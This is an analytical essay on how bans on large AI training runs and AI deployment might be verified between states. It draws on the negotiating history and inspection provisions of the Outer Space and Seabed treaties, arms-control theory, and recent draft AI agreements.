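# Verifying bans on AI capabilities that are easy to hide: lessons from the seabed and outer-space treaties

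## What a verifier of an AI ban has to establish

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party to an agreement keeps its obligations. Punishing violations is a separate task, often handled by another body. For example, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, but it mostly refers apparent breaches to governments through the UN Security Council and leaves the response to them.

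Since about 2023 a small number of researchers have studied how to verify agreements that restrict artificial intelligence. Some of the bans under discussion would be easy to break in secret. A government might train a forbidden model in a data centre that it never reported, or on chips that inspectors know about but believe are being used for something else. States faced a similar problem when they agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit, in the outer-space treaty of 1967, and off the seabed, in the seabed treaty of 1971. Few of them could see much in either place, and the treaties gave them little right to inspect.

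### The two treaties

The Outer Space Treaty opened for signature on 27 January 1967 and entered into force on 10 October that year. Under Article IV, parties may not place nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit around the Earth, install them on celestial bodies or station them in space in any other manner. The article also forbids military bases, military exercises and tests of any type of weapon on the Moon and other celestial bodies. The treaty does not define "weapons of mass destruction", but the term is commonly understood to cover nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. As the Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance* points out, the treaty does not prohibit a state from launching a nuclear-armed ballistic missile through space towards a target. The treaty had 116 parties on 1 January 2025, according to the UN Committee on the Peaceful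 Uses of Outer Space's *Status of International Agreements relating to activities in outer space* (2025).

Governments began signing the Seabed Treaty on 11 February 1971, and it took effect on 18 May 1972, once 22 of them had ratified it. It forbids nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction on or under the seabed outside a coastal zone 12 nautical miles (about 22 kilometres) wide, and it lets parties verify compliance by observation. The ban also covers "structures for launching, storing, testing or using such weapons" (University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, *Treaty on the Prohibition of the Emplacement of Nuclear Weapons*), so even an empty launch silo built for nuclear missiles would be a breach. A state may deposit its papers in Washington, London or Moscow, so no single capital's list of parties is complete. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Treaty on the Prohibition of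 the Emplacement of Nuclear Weapons* lists 90 current parties. The US State Department's *Status of the Seabed Disarmament Treaty* adds Algeria and Guatemala, and the UK government's *UK Depositary Status List* adds Serbia and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, for a total of 94.

### What an AI ban would forbid

Large AI models run on specialised chips. The usual yardstick is the H100, made by the American company Nvidia. Analysts convert other hardware into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would work at the same speed. Companies install these chips by the thousand in data centres, buildings that supply them with power, cooling and fast connections. Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the finished model. Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. The weights are stored as a file, and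 whoever holds the file can copy it. Inference means running the finished model, for instance to answer a question.

The most concrete proposals limit training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty that would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Such limits are called compute thresholds. The 10²⁴ FLOP limit is low; training DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two openly downloadable models from 2025, took about four and five times as much compute, respectively.

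A violation would consist of a hall of chips, or several linked halls, drawing power and exchanging data for weeks. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training, and in practice perhaps half that. At half speed, 1,000 of them would reach the prohibited level of 10²⁴ FLOP in 23 days. The draft treaty also forbids any group of more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth of hardware in 2025) outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s would need some four years to reach the prohibited level, but only about two weeks to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring would begin.

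A ban on training alone would become less effective over time, because better algorithms and data let developers get more capability from the same number of FLOP. Scher and colleagues would therefore also prohibit research that advances toward superintelligence (which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) and research that would undermine the treaty's verification. People could violate this research ban by developing ideas, writing code and running experiments, some small enough to run on unmonitored hardware. Inspectors may have no large building to find, and the draft treaty relies on interviews and whistleblowers.

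Other proposals would restrict AI systems based on what they can do. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support. A violation would produce a file of weights, and a dangerous model's file looks like any other model's, so a verifier has to run the model and test it. Setting a FLOP limit in place of a forbidden capability does not remove the problem, because, as Scher and colleagues concede, nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous capabilities. They set their thresholds low for that reason.

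A deployment ban would let a model exist but forbid certain uses of it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples. One rule would prohibit large-scale deployment of a model while it poses unmanageable security risks, and the other would restrict frontier models (those near the leading edge of capability) specialised for military purposes. A violation would consist of inference, in which chips loaded with the model's weights take in prompts and produce output. Testing a company's public products would not be enough to verify compliance, since a large disinformation or hacking operation need not have a public product, and a dishonest operator might recognise the tester and behave well during the test. Small deployments are even harder to verify. Baker and colleagues mostly leave them aside, though they acknowledge that a frontier model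 may not have to run at large scale to be dangerous.

### Correctness and completeness

All these bans would leave much AI work legal, so finding a building full of AI chips does not by itself prove a violation. The verifier needs to know what the chips are for. Baker and colleagues start, as nuclear safeguards do, with declarations, in which organisations report which large groups of chips they own and what they do with them. The verifier, which could be a government or an international body, then has to check that the declarations are correct, meaning that declared items are used as declared, and complete, meaning that they include everything that should be declared.

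AI chips are convenient to account for because they are specialised and expensive, and training a frontier model takes thousands of them. A verifier would find it harder to account for electricity, which has so many other uses, or for data and algorithms, which take up so little space.

Baker and colleagues adapted an IAEA framework to divide the verifier's work into four subgoals. To establish correctness, the verifier has to confirm that declared work happened as described, meaning that a given model came out of the stated training run, with the stated data and code. It then has to confirm that the work was within the rules. The second check is necessary because a developer might honestly submit a data set that contains prohibited biological sequences and hope that nobody notices.

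Completeness also requires two checks. First, the verifier has to confirm that the reported work accounts for all the chips in known data centres, so that a site with 10,000 chips cannot report work for 7,000 and use the rest for something else. Second, it has to confirm that there are no hidden clusters of chips, whether in an unreported hall of a known data centre, in a separate building, or spread across many places under one controller. If all four findings are true, it follows logically that no large violation has taken place.

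Baker and colleagues consider only large activities, those that use thousands of high-end chips for multiple months. Two thousand H100s working for two months, at the rate assumed above, perform about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, five times the limit that Scher and colleagues propose. A method could work at the scale Baker and colleagues consider and still miss breaches of the stricter ban, so a claim that an AI ban is "verifiable" means little without a threshold. Small violations can also add up. A state might hide half of a forbidden run in a declared data centre and half in an undeclared one. To guard against this, Baker and colleagues suggest setting the limit for each subgoal at, say, half the overall limit.

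*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the problem into three tasks, each concerning a different group of AI chips. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the most common type.) The tasks are to ensure that monitored chips are not put to forbidden use, ensure that newly made chips go to monitored sites, and find the existing chips that remain unmonitored. Unlike the four subgoals, this division takes time into account. If states track new production well, they have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that search to be the first part of the regime to fail as the compute needed for a violation falls, because small facilities are hard to pick out among the many ordinary buildings they resemble. Baker and colleagues also doubt that any fixed limit on compute could hold indefinitely.

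### How sure, and how soon

None of the four findings can be certain, and Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier might settle for 90 per cent confidence. Detection probability is the chance that a monitoring system detects an ongoing violation. For a regime with several subgoals, the overall probability is roughly that of the subgoal where detection is least likely, since a state that means to cheat will choose that route. If inspectors would catch a false declaration nine times in ten but find a hidden data centre only three times in ten, the regime's detection probability is about 30 per cent, and better checks on declared sites would not raise it. This is only a rule of thumb, because the least watched route may also be the most expensive for the cheat, and violations spread over several routes may be easier or harder to detect than a single one.

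False alarms, which are findings that point to a violation where there is none, are a particular problem when violations are rare. Suppose one building in 1,000 contains a hidden cluster, and a survey flags a building 90 per cent of the time if it has a cluster and 1 per cent of the time if it doesn't. The survey will flag about ten buildings without a cluster and probably the one with it, so each flag has about a one in twelve chance of being right. A more sensitive survey would usually produce more false alarms as well. Many verification methods rely on random samples and estimates, and Baker and colleagues note that it may be hard to tell a small violation from statistical noise with such methods.

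Detection is timely if it comes early enough for other parties to respond usefully. The deadline depends on how long the violation lasts and what it leaves behind. Suppose a monitoring system makes one check a month, each with a 20 per cent chance of noticing a violation. A warhead that sits on the seabed for a year is exposed to twelve checks. If the checks are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹², or about 93 per cent. A forbidden training run that ends after 23 days is exposed to one check at most, so the chance of detecting it is at most 20 per cent. A hidden data centre is more like the warhead, because it stays in place and each check adds to the chance of discovery. But finding the data centre after a year is less useful than finding the warhead after a year. A state can still remove the warhead, but the data centre's owner has had a year to copy the model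 weights, and nobody can be sure of retrieving them.

### A distinct object in a shared space

The seabed and outer-space treaties both ban certain objects from certain places. A nuclear warhead in orbit is a violation whatever its purpose, so an inspector who found one would not need to establish how it was being used. The places are also more open to other states than a country's interior is. The Outer Space Treaty rules out national claims to space and celestial bodies, and a state with a suitable ship or satellite can get near much of what the two treaties cover without crossing a border. A banned AI training run, by contrast, uses the same chips as a permitted one, so a verifier has to establish what the chips are computing. Those chips are on national territory, in a building that foreign inspectors can enter only with consent.

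The two treaties resemble different parts of the AI problem. Other states can track a satellite but may doubt that its contents match its stated purpose, which is close to the problem of a declared data centre. On the seabed, they may not know whether there is anything to examine, as with a hidden data centre. AI looks easier to verify in one respect, because a single warhead would breach either treaty, while a run above 10²⁴ FLOP takes hundreds of costly chips if it is to finish within a few months. Applying the treaties' experience to AI therefore requires separating the parts that depended on a distinct object in a shared space from those that would still hold for ordinary hardware inside a state's own borders.

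## Why states accepted bans they could barely inspect

The governments that negotiated the two treaties knew how to write inspections into an agreement. The United States usually demanded them during the Cold War, and the Soviet Union proposed them for the seabed. The negotiators dropped most of the inspections from the final texts, largely because an inspector looking for a forbidden weapon would also see things the host wanted to hide.

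### Too little access, or too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) built a general theory around this problem. They note that weapons are expensive, so two rivals could both gain by agreeing to the outcome an arms race would produce and saving the money. The usual explanation for why they don't is fear of secret cheating. But a state can remove that fear by letting its rival inspect it, so Coe and Vaynman ask why states so rarely do.

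Their model has two states, which can be called the host and the monitor. The host might arm in secret, and the monitor offers it better terms in their disputes if it doesn't. In each period the host can pay a cost *k* for a secret programme, which succeeds with probability λ. If the programme hasn't yet succeeded, the monitor notices it with probability τ. Leaving aside the lower value that states put on the future, the monitor can make honesty worthwhile if

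(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × *S* ≥ λ × *G* − *k*

Here *S* is what the two states together save by avoiding an arms race or a war, and *G* is how much better off the host would be with the new weapons than if the monitor caught and punished it. The left-hand side is what the host can expect to lose by cheating, and the right-hand side is what it can expect to gain. The monitor can offer a reward of at most *S*, and will withdraw the reward if it catches the host or if the programme succeeds, since everyone then learns of the weapons.

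As an invented example, suppose a programme has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period, *k* is 1, *G* is 100 and *S* is 20. To meet the condition, the monitor needs at least a 39 per cent chance of noticing the programme. If the chance of success is 20 per cent instead, that minimum rises to 94 per cent. Faster programmes and bigger prizes both require much closer monitoring.

Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. If the monitor can meet it with spies, satellites and other means that need no help from the host, the two states can make a "closed" deal, which has no inspections. Otherwise they need an "open" deal, in which the host grants access.

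Access creates a second condition, the security requirement. Inspectors who visit a base to look for forbidden missiles may also learn how to attack it. If they learn enough, the monitor may do better by using that knowledge in a war or an arms race than by keeping the agreement. The host can foresee this, so it limits what inspectors see. Suppose that in the example above the host can safely allow only enough access to give the monitor a 60 per cent chance of detection. A deal is then possible for the slower programme, which requires 39 per cent, but not for the faster one, which requires 94 per cent, even though both states would gain from a deal. In the model, if access revealed only whether the host was complying, the two states could always find a deal, even with imperfect monitoring.

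A ban is harder to agree on when the banned item is small, quick to make or similar to something civilian, because inspectors must search more places more closely. It is also harder when inspectors might see other secrets at the same sites. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships, which took years to build in yards that spies could watch, but they reached no such agreement on aircraft. Factories could switch quickly from civilian to military planes, and Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

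Coe and Vaynman also apply the theory to Iraq's weapons programmes after 1990 and to the Cold War. The records they cite show officials weighing the secrets that inspections would reveal against the proof of compliance they would provide. It is harder to show that the states would have reached agreement if they had had no secrets to protect. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* makes the related point that both sides have to be open to a deal in principle before the details of verification matter.

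### Bombs in orbit

In 1960, President Eisenhower proposed a ban on nuclear weapons in space. *Modern arms control verification for the Outer Space Treaty* (Porteous, 2025) reports that he insisted on "appropriate verification" through the United Nations, which would have meant inspecting spacecraft. The Soviet Union refused to separate space from wider disarmament, and would not accept limits in space unless the United States gave up its missile bases abroad.

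By 1962 the United States was photographing the Soviet Union from satellites. The agency responsible for them, the National Reconnaissance Office, was secret until 1992. On 26 May President Kennedy signed *National Security Action Memorandum No. 156* (1962), which ordered officials to find a negotiating position that would let disarmament talks continue without "compromising highly classified programs". The group that took on the job became known as the NSAM 156 Committee. It immediately had to deal with a Canadian proposal, made in Geneva about a month earlier, to ban nuclear weapons in space without waiting for general disarmament.

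The committee recommended opposing such a ban. Porteous describes its opposition as unanimous, although Buono (2025), in *The Province of All Mankind*, mentions internal disagreements. The Canadian proposal had no inspections, which went against American policy, but defence officials feared that inspectors near American spacecraft would discover what the spy satellites could do. Inspections might not have worked either, since the United States had no means of detecting a warhead once it was in orbit. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the committee saw no level of access that would be enough to verify the ban without exposing military secrets.

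On 8 July 1962, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton nuclear weapon 400 kilometres above the Pacific. The test, called Starfish Prime, damaged or destroyed eight of the 24 satellites then in orbit and left a belt of radiation that lasted for about five years. Porteous traces the Outer Space Treaty to the recognition that such weapons endanger every satellite. The test more directly affected the talks about banning nuclear tests, because Kennedy worried that further explosions in space would endanger astronauts and the planned Moon landing. But it also gave any country with satellites a reason not to want nuclear weapons used near them.

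Later that month Kennedy asked whether the United States had to insist on inspection "on all subjects". He wanted officials to study a ban in the form of a non-binding declaration of intent, which each country would check with its own equipment. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, objected that the Soviet Union could secretly develop an orbital weapon while the United States held back, and that a ban without inspections would set a bad precedent. The CIA worried that Soviet negotiators would try to add a ban on spy satellites. Kennedy overruled them on 2 October 1962. Two weeks later, during the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet officials rejected the idea and again raised the issue of the American bases.

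The Soviet position changed the following summer, after the two countries had signed a partial ban on nuclear tests. In September 1963 a Soviet diplomat, Igor Usachev, told Raymond Garthoff of the State Department that Moscow had been "very wary" of possible demands for inspection. Garthoff replied that the United States would not insist on inspection. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, soon publicly offered a ban, and on 17 October the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted Resolution 1884, which called on states not to station weapons of mass destruction in space. The Outer Space Treaty later incorporated its language.

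The American fear is well documented, but there is less direct evidence of what the Soviet Union was afraid of revealing. The Space Review's *Bombs in orbit* reports that Moscow agreed to the 1963 ban on condition that nobody would inspect payloads before launch. Such inspections would have brought foreigners close to Soviet rockets, and Buono finds that in the test-ban talks the Soviet Union feared showing how much weaker its arsenal was than the American one. By 1966 the Americans were just as firm, and their negotiators had instructions to abandon the treaty talks if access to satellites became a requirement.

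Both governments could accept such weak checks because they had little to gain from cheating. In September 1962 the deputy secretary of defence, Roswell Gilpatric, said publicly that putting nuclear weapons in orbit was not a rational strategy for the foreseeable future. An internal American paper of December 1966 argued that a single weapon in space would not upset the strategic balance, and that a force large enough to matter would be very hard to hide. In the formula above, *G* was small for one bomb, and τ was high for a large force. The U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States* gives a similar reason for supporting the 1963 resolution: American tracking systems could detect launches and objects in orbit. The Joint Chiefs accepted the treaty in 1966 but warned that the United States could not tell whether an orbiting object carried a nuclear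 weapon.

### Three inspections or seven

Underground nuclear tests were a harder case because seismologists could not always tell an explosion from an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted the right to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was offering three visits a year and the United States was asking for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept. No technical expert had worked out either one, as Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*.

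The difference between three and seven visits looks small compared with the uncertainty that either would have left. Suppose 50 suspicious tremors occurred in a year, one of them a secret test, and inspectors chose sites at random. Seven visits would have had a 14 per cent chance of including the test, and three visits a 6 per cent chance. Inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but a determined sceptic could still have rejected either number of visits as too low. The Soviet Union also saw each extra visit as another chance for espionage.

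The two sides also disagreed about how the inspections would work, and Khrushchev later withdrew his offer. In July 1963 negotiators turned to a narrower treaty and finished it in ten days. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side trusted its own instruments to detect violations. Underground tests stayed legal and continued for decades. The governments kept their secrets by limiting the ban to what they could verify without entering each other's territory.

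### Two drafts for the seabed

The Soviet Union and the United States swapped their usual roles in the seabed negotiations. *Seabed Arms Control Treaty*, a negotiating history published by the Federation of American Scientists, describes the drafts they submitted in 1969. The Soviet draft of 18 March would have banned all military uses of the seabed more than 12 miles from the coast and opened all installations there to inspection by any state that opened its own. The American draft of 22 May would have banned only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, but it applied from three miles out.

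The United States argued that nobody could verify a ban on every kind of weapon. It also objected that the Soviet inspection clause followed the Outer Space Treaty's rules for the Moon, where no state had a claim to territory. Many states had claims on the seabed, and many kinds of legitimate work were in progress or possible there. The Americans also said that no state would risk breaking the treaty for one or two weapons, and that a nuclear installation would be so large and elaborate that other countries would notice its construction without going inside.

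The United States also had listening systems to protect. They were fixed to the ocean floor to track submarines, and it considered them essential to its defence. The Soviet draft would have outlawed them. A treaty that combined the American scope with the Soviet inspection clause would have left them legal but open to Soviet inspectors. American delegates gave practical reasons for refusing entry, such as the danger of opening equipment under high pressure in deep water. Those reasons were plausible, but the listening systems are also a good example of the neighbouring secrets in Coe and Vaynman's theory. The Soviet Union may have offered inspections knowing that the United States would refuse.

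On 7 October 1969 the United States and the Soviet Union presented a joint draft of the seabed treaty in Geneva. It combined the narrower American ban with the Soviet 12-mile limit, and gave parties a right to verify one another's activities without interfering with them. The American delegate explained that this right did not include entering an installation.

Other states found the draft too vague. Coastal states worried that foreign ships might use verification as a cover for infringing their rights over the resources of the continental shelf, the shallower seabed next to their coasts. Smaller states doubted they had the technology to check anything. India's delegate asked how anyone could verify compliance if a nuclear power could refuse both to disclose its activities and to allow access. But Britain accepted the draft. Its delegate, Lord Chalfont, said arms control would make no progress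 if governments always demanded complete certainty, and that no state would leave nuclear weapons unguarded on the sea floor.

Canada's working paper, numbered CCD/270, tried to spell out what the right to verify meant:

- A party with doubts would first observe the activity and then consult the state responsible. If that failed, it could give notice and carry out an inspection without disturbing the work.
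- If the suspected state would not cooperate, the matter could go to the UN Security Council. Canada wanted access to the installation to be available as a last resort.
- States without the necessary equipment could ask for help from another party or through the UN Secretary-General.
- Coastal states would receive notice of any verification on their continental shelf and could take part.

The superpowers accepted much of the procedure Canada proposed while giving up little secrecy. By April 1970 their revised draft included everything in a later version of the Canadian paper except its references to international procedures and the Secretary-General. Nigeria complained that Canada had already weakened that version, particularly on inspection of the continental shelf. After further revisions, including a mention of UN procedures, the General Assembly approved the treaty in December 1970 by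 104 votes to 2. Smaller states gained notice, consultation and a way to ask for help, but no right to enter seabed installations.

### What inspectors could learn about AI

Most of the conditions that made weak verification acceptable in space and on the seabed are missing for AI. A forbidden training run can finish within weeks, which means a high λ, and it looks like permitted work from outside. If the resulting model gave its owner a decisive advantage, *G* would be very large. All of this raises the access a monitor would need. Technologies with both civilian and military uses pose a further problem, because states want to restrain the military competition without losing the civilian benefits (Vaynman and Volpe 2023, *Dual Use Deception*).

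That access could also be unusually revealing. To check that a run stayed below a FLOP limit, an inspector would want to know how many chips it used and for how long. Someone who also knew how well the model performed could work out how efficient the developer's methods were. To find out what the run was for, the inspector might ask to see the training code and data, which competitors would like to have. The weights are even more sensitive because an inspector who copied them would have the model itself, a risk that inspecting a missile doesn't carry.

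Military use of AI gives states more to hide. Inference records might show which agencies rely on a model and when their demand rises, perhaps before an operation. A complete list of AI data centres would help anyone planning to bomb or hack them. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be less threatening at civilian sites that play no part in national security. By that standard, an ordinary commercial data centre should be easier to open to inspectors than one on a military base, but the distinction is less useful if the same company also works for the armed forces.

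Daley considers an agreement between the United States and China that would provide warning but leave both free to build more powerful models. Each would declare training runs above a certain size in advance, and a joint body would compare records of chip use with inventories and request visits when something looked wrong. He argues that even under such an agreement, solving one verification problem can make another worse. AI tools that help the joint body find suspicious patterns in the records would also help it infer secrets from legitimate work. If the two countries then shared less, more doubt would remain, and domestic opponents of the agreement could use it to demand more checks.

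The Cold War offers a partial counterexample. When satellites became good enough to count missile launchers, the United States stopped insisting on inspections to count them, and the superpowers agreed to limit them. Better monitoring helped because neither side needed the other's permission to use it. Satellites would have exposed the same secrets without a treaty, so signing one revealed nothing more. Daley's warning applies most strongly to records and visits that are available only with a state's agreement, and much of AI verification would depend on these.

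He also argues that a state may have little reason to join if it expects a lead in AI to become permanent, because giving its rival warning would weaken its advantage, however well the agreement protected its secrets. Coe and Vaynman find that a deal is always possible when monitoring gives nothing else away, but they assume that arming is an expense both states would like to avoid and that the monitor can offer enough to make restraint worthwhile. AI development also brings in money and has many civilian uses, so stopping it may save nothing overall, and a country that is behind may have nothing to offer that is worth a permanent lead. They acknowledge that their model leaves out what states lose by restricting civilian activity. The objection is therefore strongest against a ban. Under an agreement that requires only notice, states give up less, and a leader who is unsure of staying ahead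 might still want warning of what its rival is doing.

### Checks that reveal less

A monitor could also try to learn little beyond whether the other side was complying. The United States and the Soviet Union did this in the INF Treaty of 1987, which eliminated their land-based intermediate-range missiles. In the early 1980s the United States had proposed inspections at any time in any missile-related facility, then realised that it could not accept such inspections itself. Later negotiations settled on a more limited system. At one factory, a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the site was the banned type without revealing technical details of the permitted missiles made there.

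Privacy-preserving checks on AI chips would be designed to achieve the same result. Daley describes hardware that could confirm cryptographically how it had been used without revealing the training process. If such checks worked, a host could allow much more verification before putting its secrets at risk, and states could reach some agreements that are impossible now.

The INF precedent is encouraging, but a missile has physical features that a sensor can measure, while an AI check would have to establish facts about software. The sensor also only partly explains the agreement, because Soviet leaders had come to believe that their military's secrecy protected waste and incompetence more than it protected Soviet power.

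The host would also have to trust the check. In Iraq, the CIA penetrated UN inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact people plotting against Saddam Hussein. His government obstructed inspections of his palaces and security services even after it had suspended its weapons programmes, and American officials took this as evidence that it was hiding weapons. A state that suspected a hidden function in a verification device might obstruct its use, and a rival might take this as evidence that the state was hiding a banned capability.

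These checks would also work only on chips the monitor knows about. To look for hidden ones, inspectors might have to enter military bases and other closed sites, where they could see secrets unrelated to AI.

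## Who may look, and where

Both treaties give parties some rights to watch or visit, but these rights do not always cover the places where a weapon would be. On the seabed, a party may watch what another party is doing but has no right to open anything. In space, parties may visit one another's bases on the Moon, where none exist yet, but may not inspect the inside of a satellite orbiting the Earth. The main AI proposal would require far more access, and on national territory.

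### The seabed: watching from outside

Article III of the *Seabed Treaty* (1971) gives each party the right to "verify through observations" what other parties do on the seabed more than 12 miles from the coast. The observer doesn't need prior suspicion, notice or permission, but it must not interfere. The right covers all seabed activities, including drilling and research, which makes sense because a hidden weapon might resemble ordinary equipment.

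The seabed treaty does not define observation. A party could presumably film an installation from a submersible or listen to it. The American delegate interpreted the treaty as not requiring the owner to let anyone in or disclose lawful activities. Inspection can come only at a later stage, and usually by agreement.

Parties may observe with their own equipment, with another party's help or through "appropriate international procedures" within the United Nations. The treaty created no such procedures, so a state without deep-sea vessels would probably have to ask a better-equipped ally. Observers must respect the freedoms of the high seas and the coastal state's rights over the resources of its continental shelf.

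Much of this observation was already possible, since ships could sail over the deep seabed and lower a camera. Article III makes it harder for a state to object to being watched, and obliges it to consult if doubts remain.

The ban covers a slightly larger area than the right of observation. Within 12 miles, the coastal state may keep nuclear weapons on the seabed, and the ban does not apply to any state beneath the coastal state's territorial waters. But if those waters extend only three miles, the ban still binds other states between three and 12 miles, where Article III gives nobody a right to observe them. This gap mattered more in 1971, when some coastal states claimed narrow territorial waters, than it does now that most claim 12 miles.

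The United States had tried to design a ban suited to this kind of watching. The U.S. Department of State's *Telegram 75159 From the Department of State to the Mission in Geneva* (1969) explained to the diplomats presenting the first American draft that it covered only fixed weapons, partly because mobile ones would be hard to find and identify. The department also thought entering a single installation in deep water could require long preparation, a great deal of money and equipment built for that installation. It was willing to reconsider at a later conference if technology improved.

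### Space: the Moon but not Earth orbit

Article XII of the *Outer Space Treaty* (1967) grants much broader access. Anything a party has built or landed on the Moon or another celestial body, including bases and vehicles, "shall be open to representatives of other States Parties". Visitors must give reasonable advance notice so that both sides can consult and take safety precautions. Access must also be reciprocal, which presumably means that a state that closes its own base cannot insist on visiting anyone else's.

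Nothing similar applies in Earth orbit. Article X only requires parties to "consider" requests to observe the flight of space objects, on terms that the states concerned would have to agree on. On the most natural reading, it covers a state that wants to follow its own spacecraft from a tracking station abroad, not one that wants to track other countries' satellites. Brazil understood the article to be about tracking facilities and declared, according to the UK government's record, that these would depend on agreement between the states involved.

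Under Article XI of the Outer Space Treaty, parties agree to inform the UN Secretary-General, the public and scientists about the nature, conduct, locations and results of their space activities, but only "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable". The article sets no deadline and gives nobody the right to check the information. A government with a secret satellite can describe it vaguely and claim to have disclosed as much as was feasible.

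Two other articles protect the satellite itself. Under Article VIII, the state that registered an object keeps jurisdiction and control over it in space. Under Article IX, a state must consult others before doing anything that might harmfully interfere with their peaceful activities. A state may therefore fly a spacecraft near another state's satellite and photograph it, but the treaty gives it no right to open or capture the satellite.

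The gap arose partly from the negotiations. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Outer Space Treaty*, an official history with the treaty text, the American draft of June 1966 covered only celestial bodies, while the Soviet draft covered all of space. The United States accepted the wider scope, but the right to visit still applied only on celestial bodies. At the time, both countries had satellites to protect but no base on the Moon.

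### A duty not to hide

Neither treaty stops a party from hiding its activities from observers. The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with this problem in two agreements signed in May 1972, at the end of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against missiles, and the Interim Agreement limited offensive missiles. *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, a State Department account, describes intensive research into ways of verifying such limits without access to the other side's territory. Both agreements relied on national technical means, such as satellites and radar.

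In Article XII of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), each country promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means or use "deliberate concealment measures" that impeded them. The Interim Agreement contained the same promises.

The promise not to interfere protected the observer by ruling out, for example, the jamming or blinding of a satellite. It also gave American spy satellites a legal standing that the CIA had feared in 1962 they might lose. The promise applied only to monitoring consistent with international law, which covers a satellite but not a spy plane in the other country's airspace. A joint commission handled questions about accidental interference. Under the Seabed Treaty, by contrast, the observer must not interfere with the activity being observed.

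The promise not to conceal made hiding itself a violation. If Soviet crews had stretched covers over a missile site to defeat American satellites, the United States could have complained about the covers without proving what was underneath. An observer who finds a covered structure on the seabed can only raise doubts about what is inside, because the cover itself is not a violation. The promise not to conceal did, however, exempt each country's current practices for building, assembling, converting or overhauling weapons. It therefore preserved what satellites could already see but did little to reveal anything else. For example, a factory that had always assembled missiles indoors could continue to do so.

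The ABM Treaty also made satellite monitoring easier by limiting where defences could be. Each country could initially have two areas, each with a radius of 150 kilometres and no more than 100 launchers, and could not deploy mobile launchers. Any launcher outside these areas, except at agreed test ranges, was a violation, however few the country had in total.

American withdrawal from the treaty took effect on 13 June 2002, as FAS notes, but the draft AI agreement by Scher and colleagues includes the same two promises. They work less well for AI. Missile silos are outdoors, so a satellite can count them unless somebody covers them. Data centres have roofs for ordinary reasons, so even a government that conceals nothing reveals only the outside of the building, its power supply and its cooling equipment. A ban on concealment might stop a government from disguising a data centre as a smelter,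 but the chips inside would still be out of sight.

The AI draft also leaves out the exception for current practices and counts cyber operations as national technical means. Read literally, the draft might forbid a company from securing its network against a foreign intelligence service. Scher and colleagues probably do not intend this, and the company's government could reply that hacking is inconsistent with international law. A real treaty would still have to settle which digital protections count as interference.

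### What the AI draft asks for

The access that Scher and colleagues propose depends on what counts as a covered chip cluster. Their draft defines this as a group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, or more than 1,280 gigabytes (GB) of accelerator memory, the fast memory attached to the chips. An H100 has 80 GB, so 16 of them are exactly at both limits. Nine chips as fast as an H100 but with twice the memory would exceed the memory limit with little more than half the permitted computing power. The memory limit is meant to make it harder to split a forbidden training run among many small groups of chips.

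Chips count as one group if they are in the same place, exchange data at more than 25 gigabits a second, or work together on a task. Two servers with eight H100s each would be exempt, but a third such server in the same building would bring all 24 chips under the rules.

Governments would have 120 days to find every covered cluster in their territory, move it to a declared site and send a register to the draft's technical body, which coordinates inspections. The register would list the location, type and number of the chips, with serial numbers where available, and governments would update it at least every 90 days. Anyone moving chips would have to give 14 days' notice and get approval, and inspectors could watch the transfer. Broken chips would count as working until the technical body had certified their destruction. The 120-day deadline looks optimistic, since Scher and colleagues' own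 timetable allows two years to find clusters of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents.

Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights.

Keeping the chips at declared sites also changes what an inspector has to prove. A covered cluster anywhere else would be a violation whatever it was computing, just as an ABM launcher was a violation outside the permitted areas. An inspector who found 24 H100s in an undeclared warehouse would not need to know what they had been running, so their owner would gain nothing by erasing the records. The draft thus recreates one advantage of the seabed and space bans, under which finding the object is enough to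 prove a violation, but only for chips outside declared sites.

At those sites, parties would accept continuous verification. Possible methods in the draft include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, devices on the chips, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. If the technical body decided it could not be sure what the chips were doing, their owner would have to switch them off. On the seabed, by contrast, an activity can continue while another party has doubts about it.

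Inspectors would learn even more about training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer would have to report all its code and data before starting, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The inspectors could examine the code and data under supervision but not take them away.

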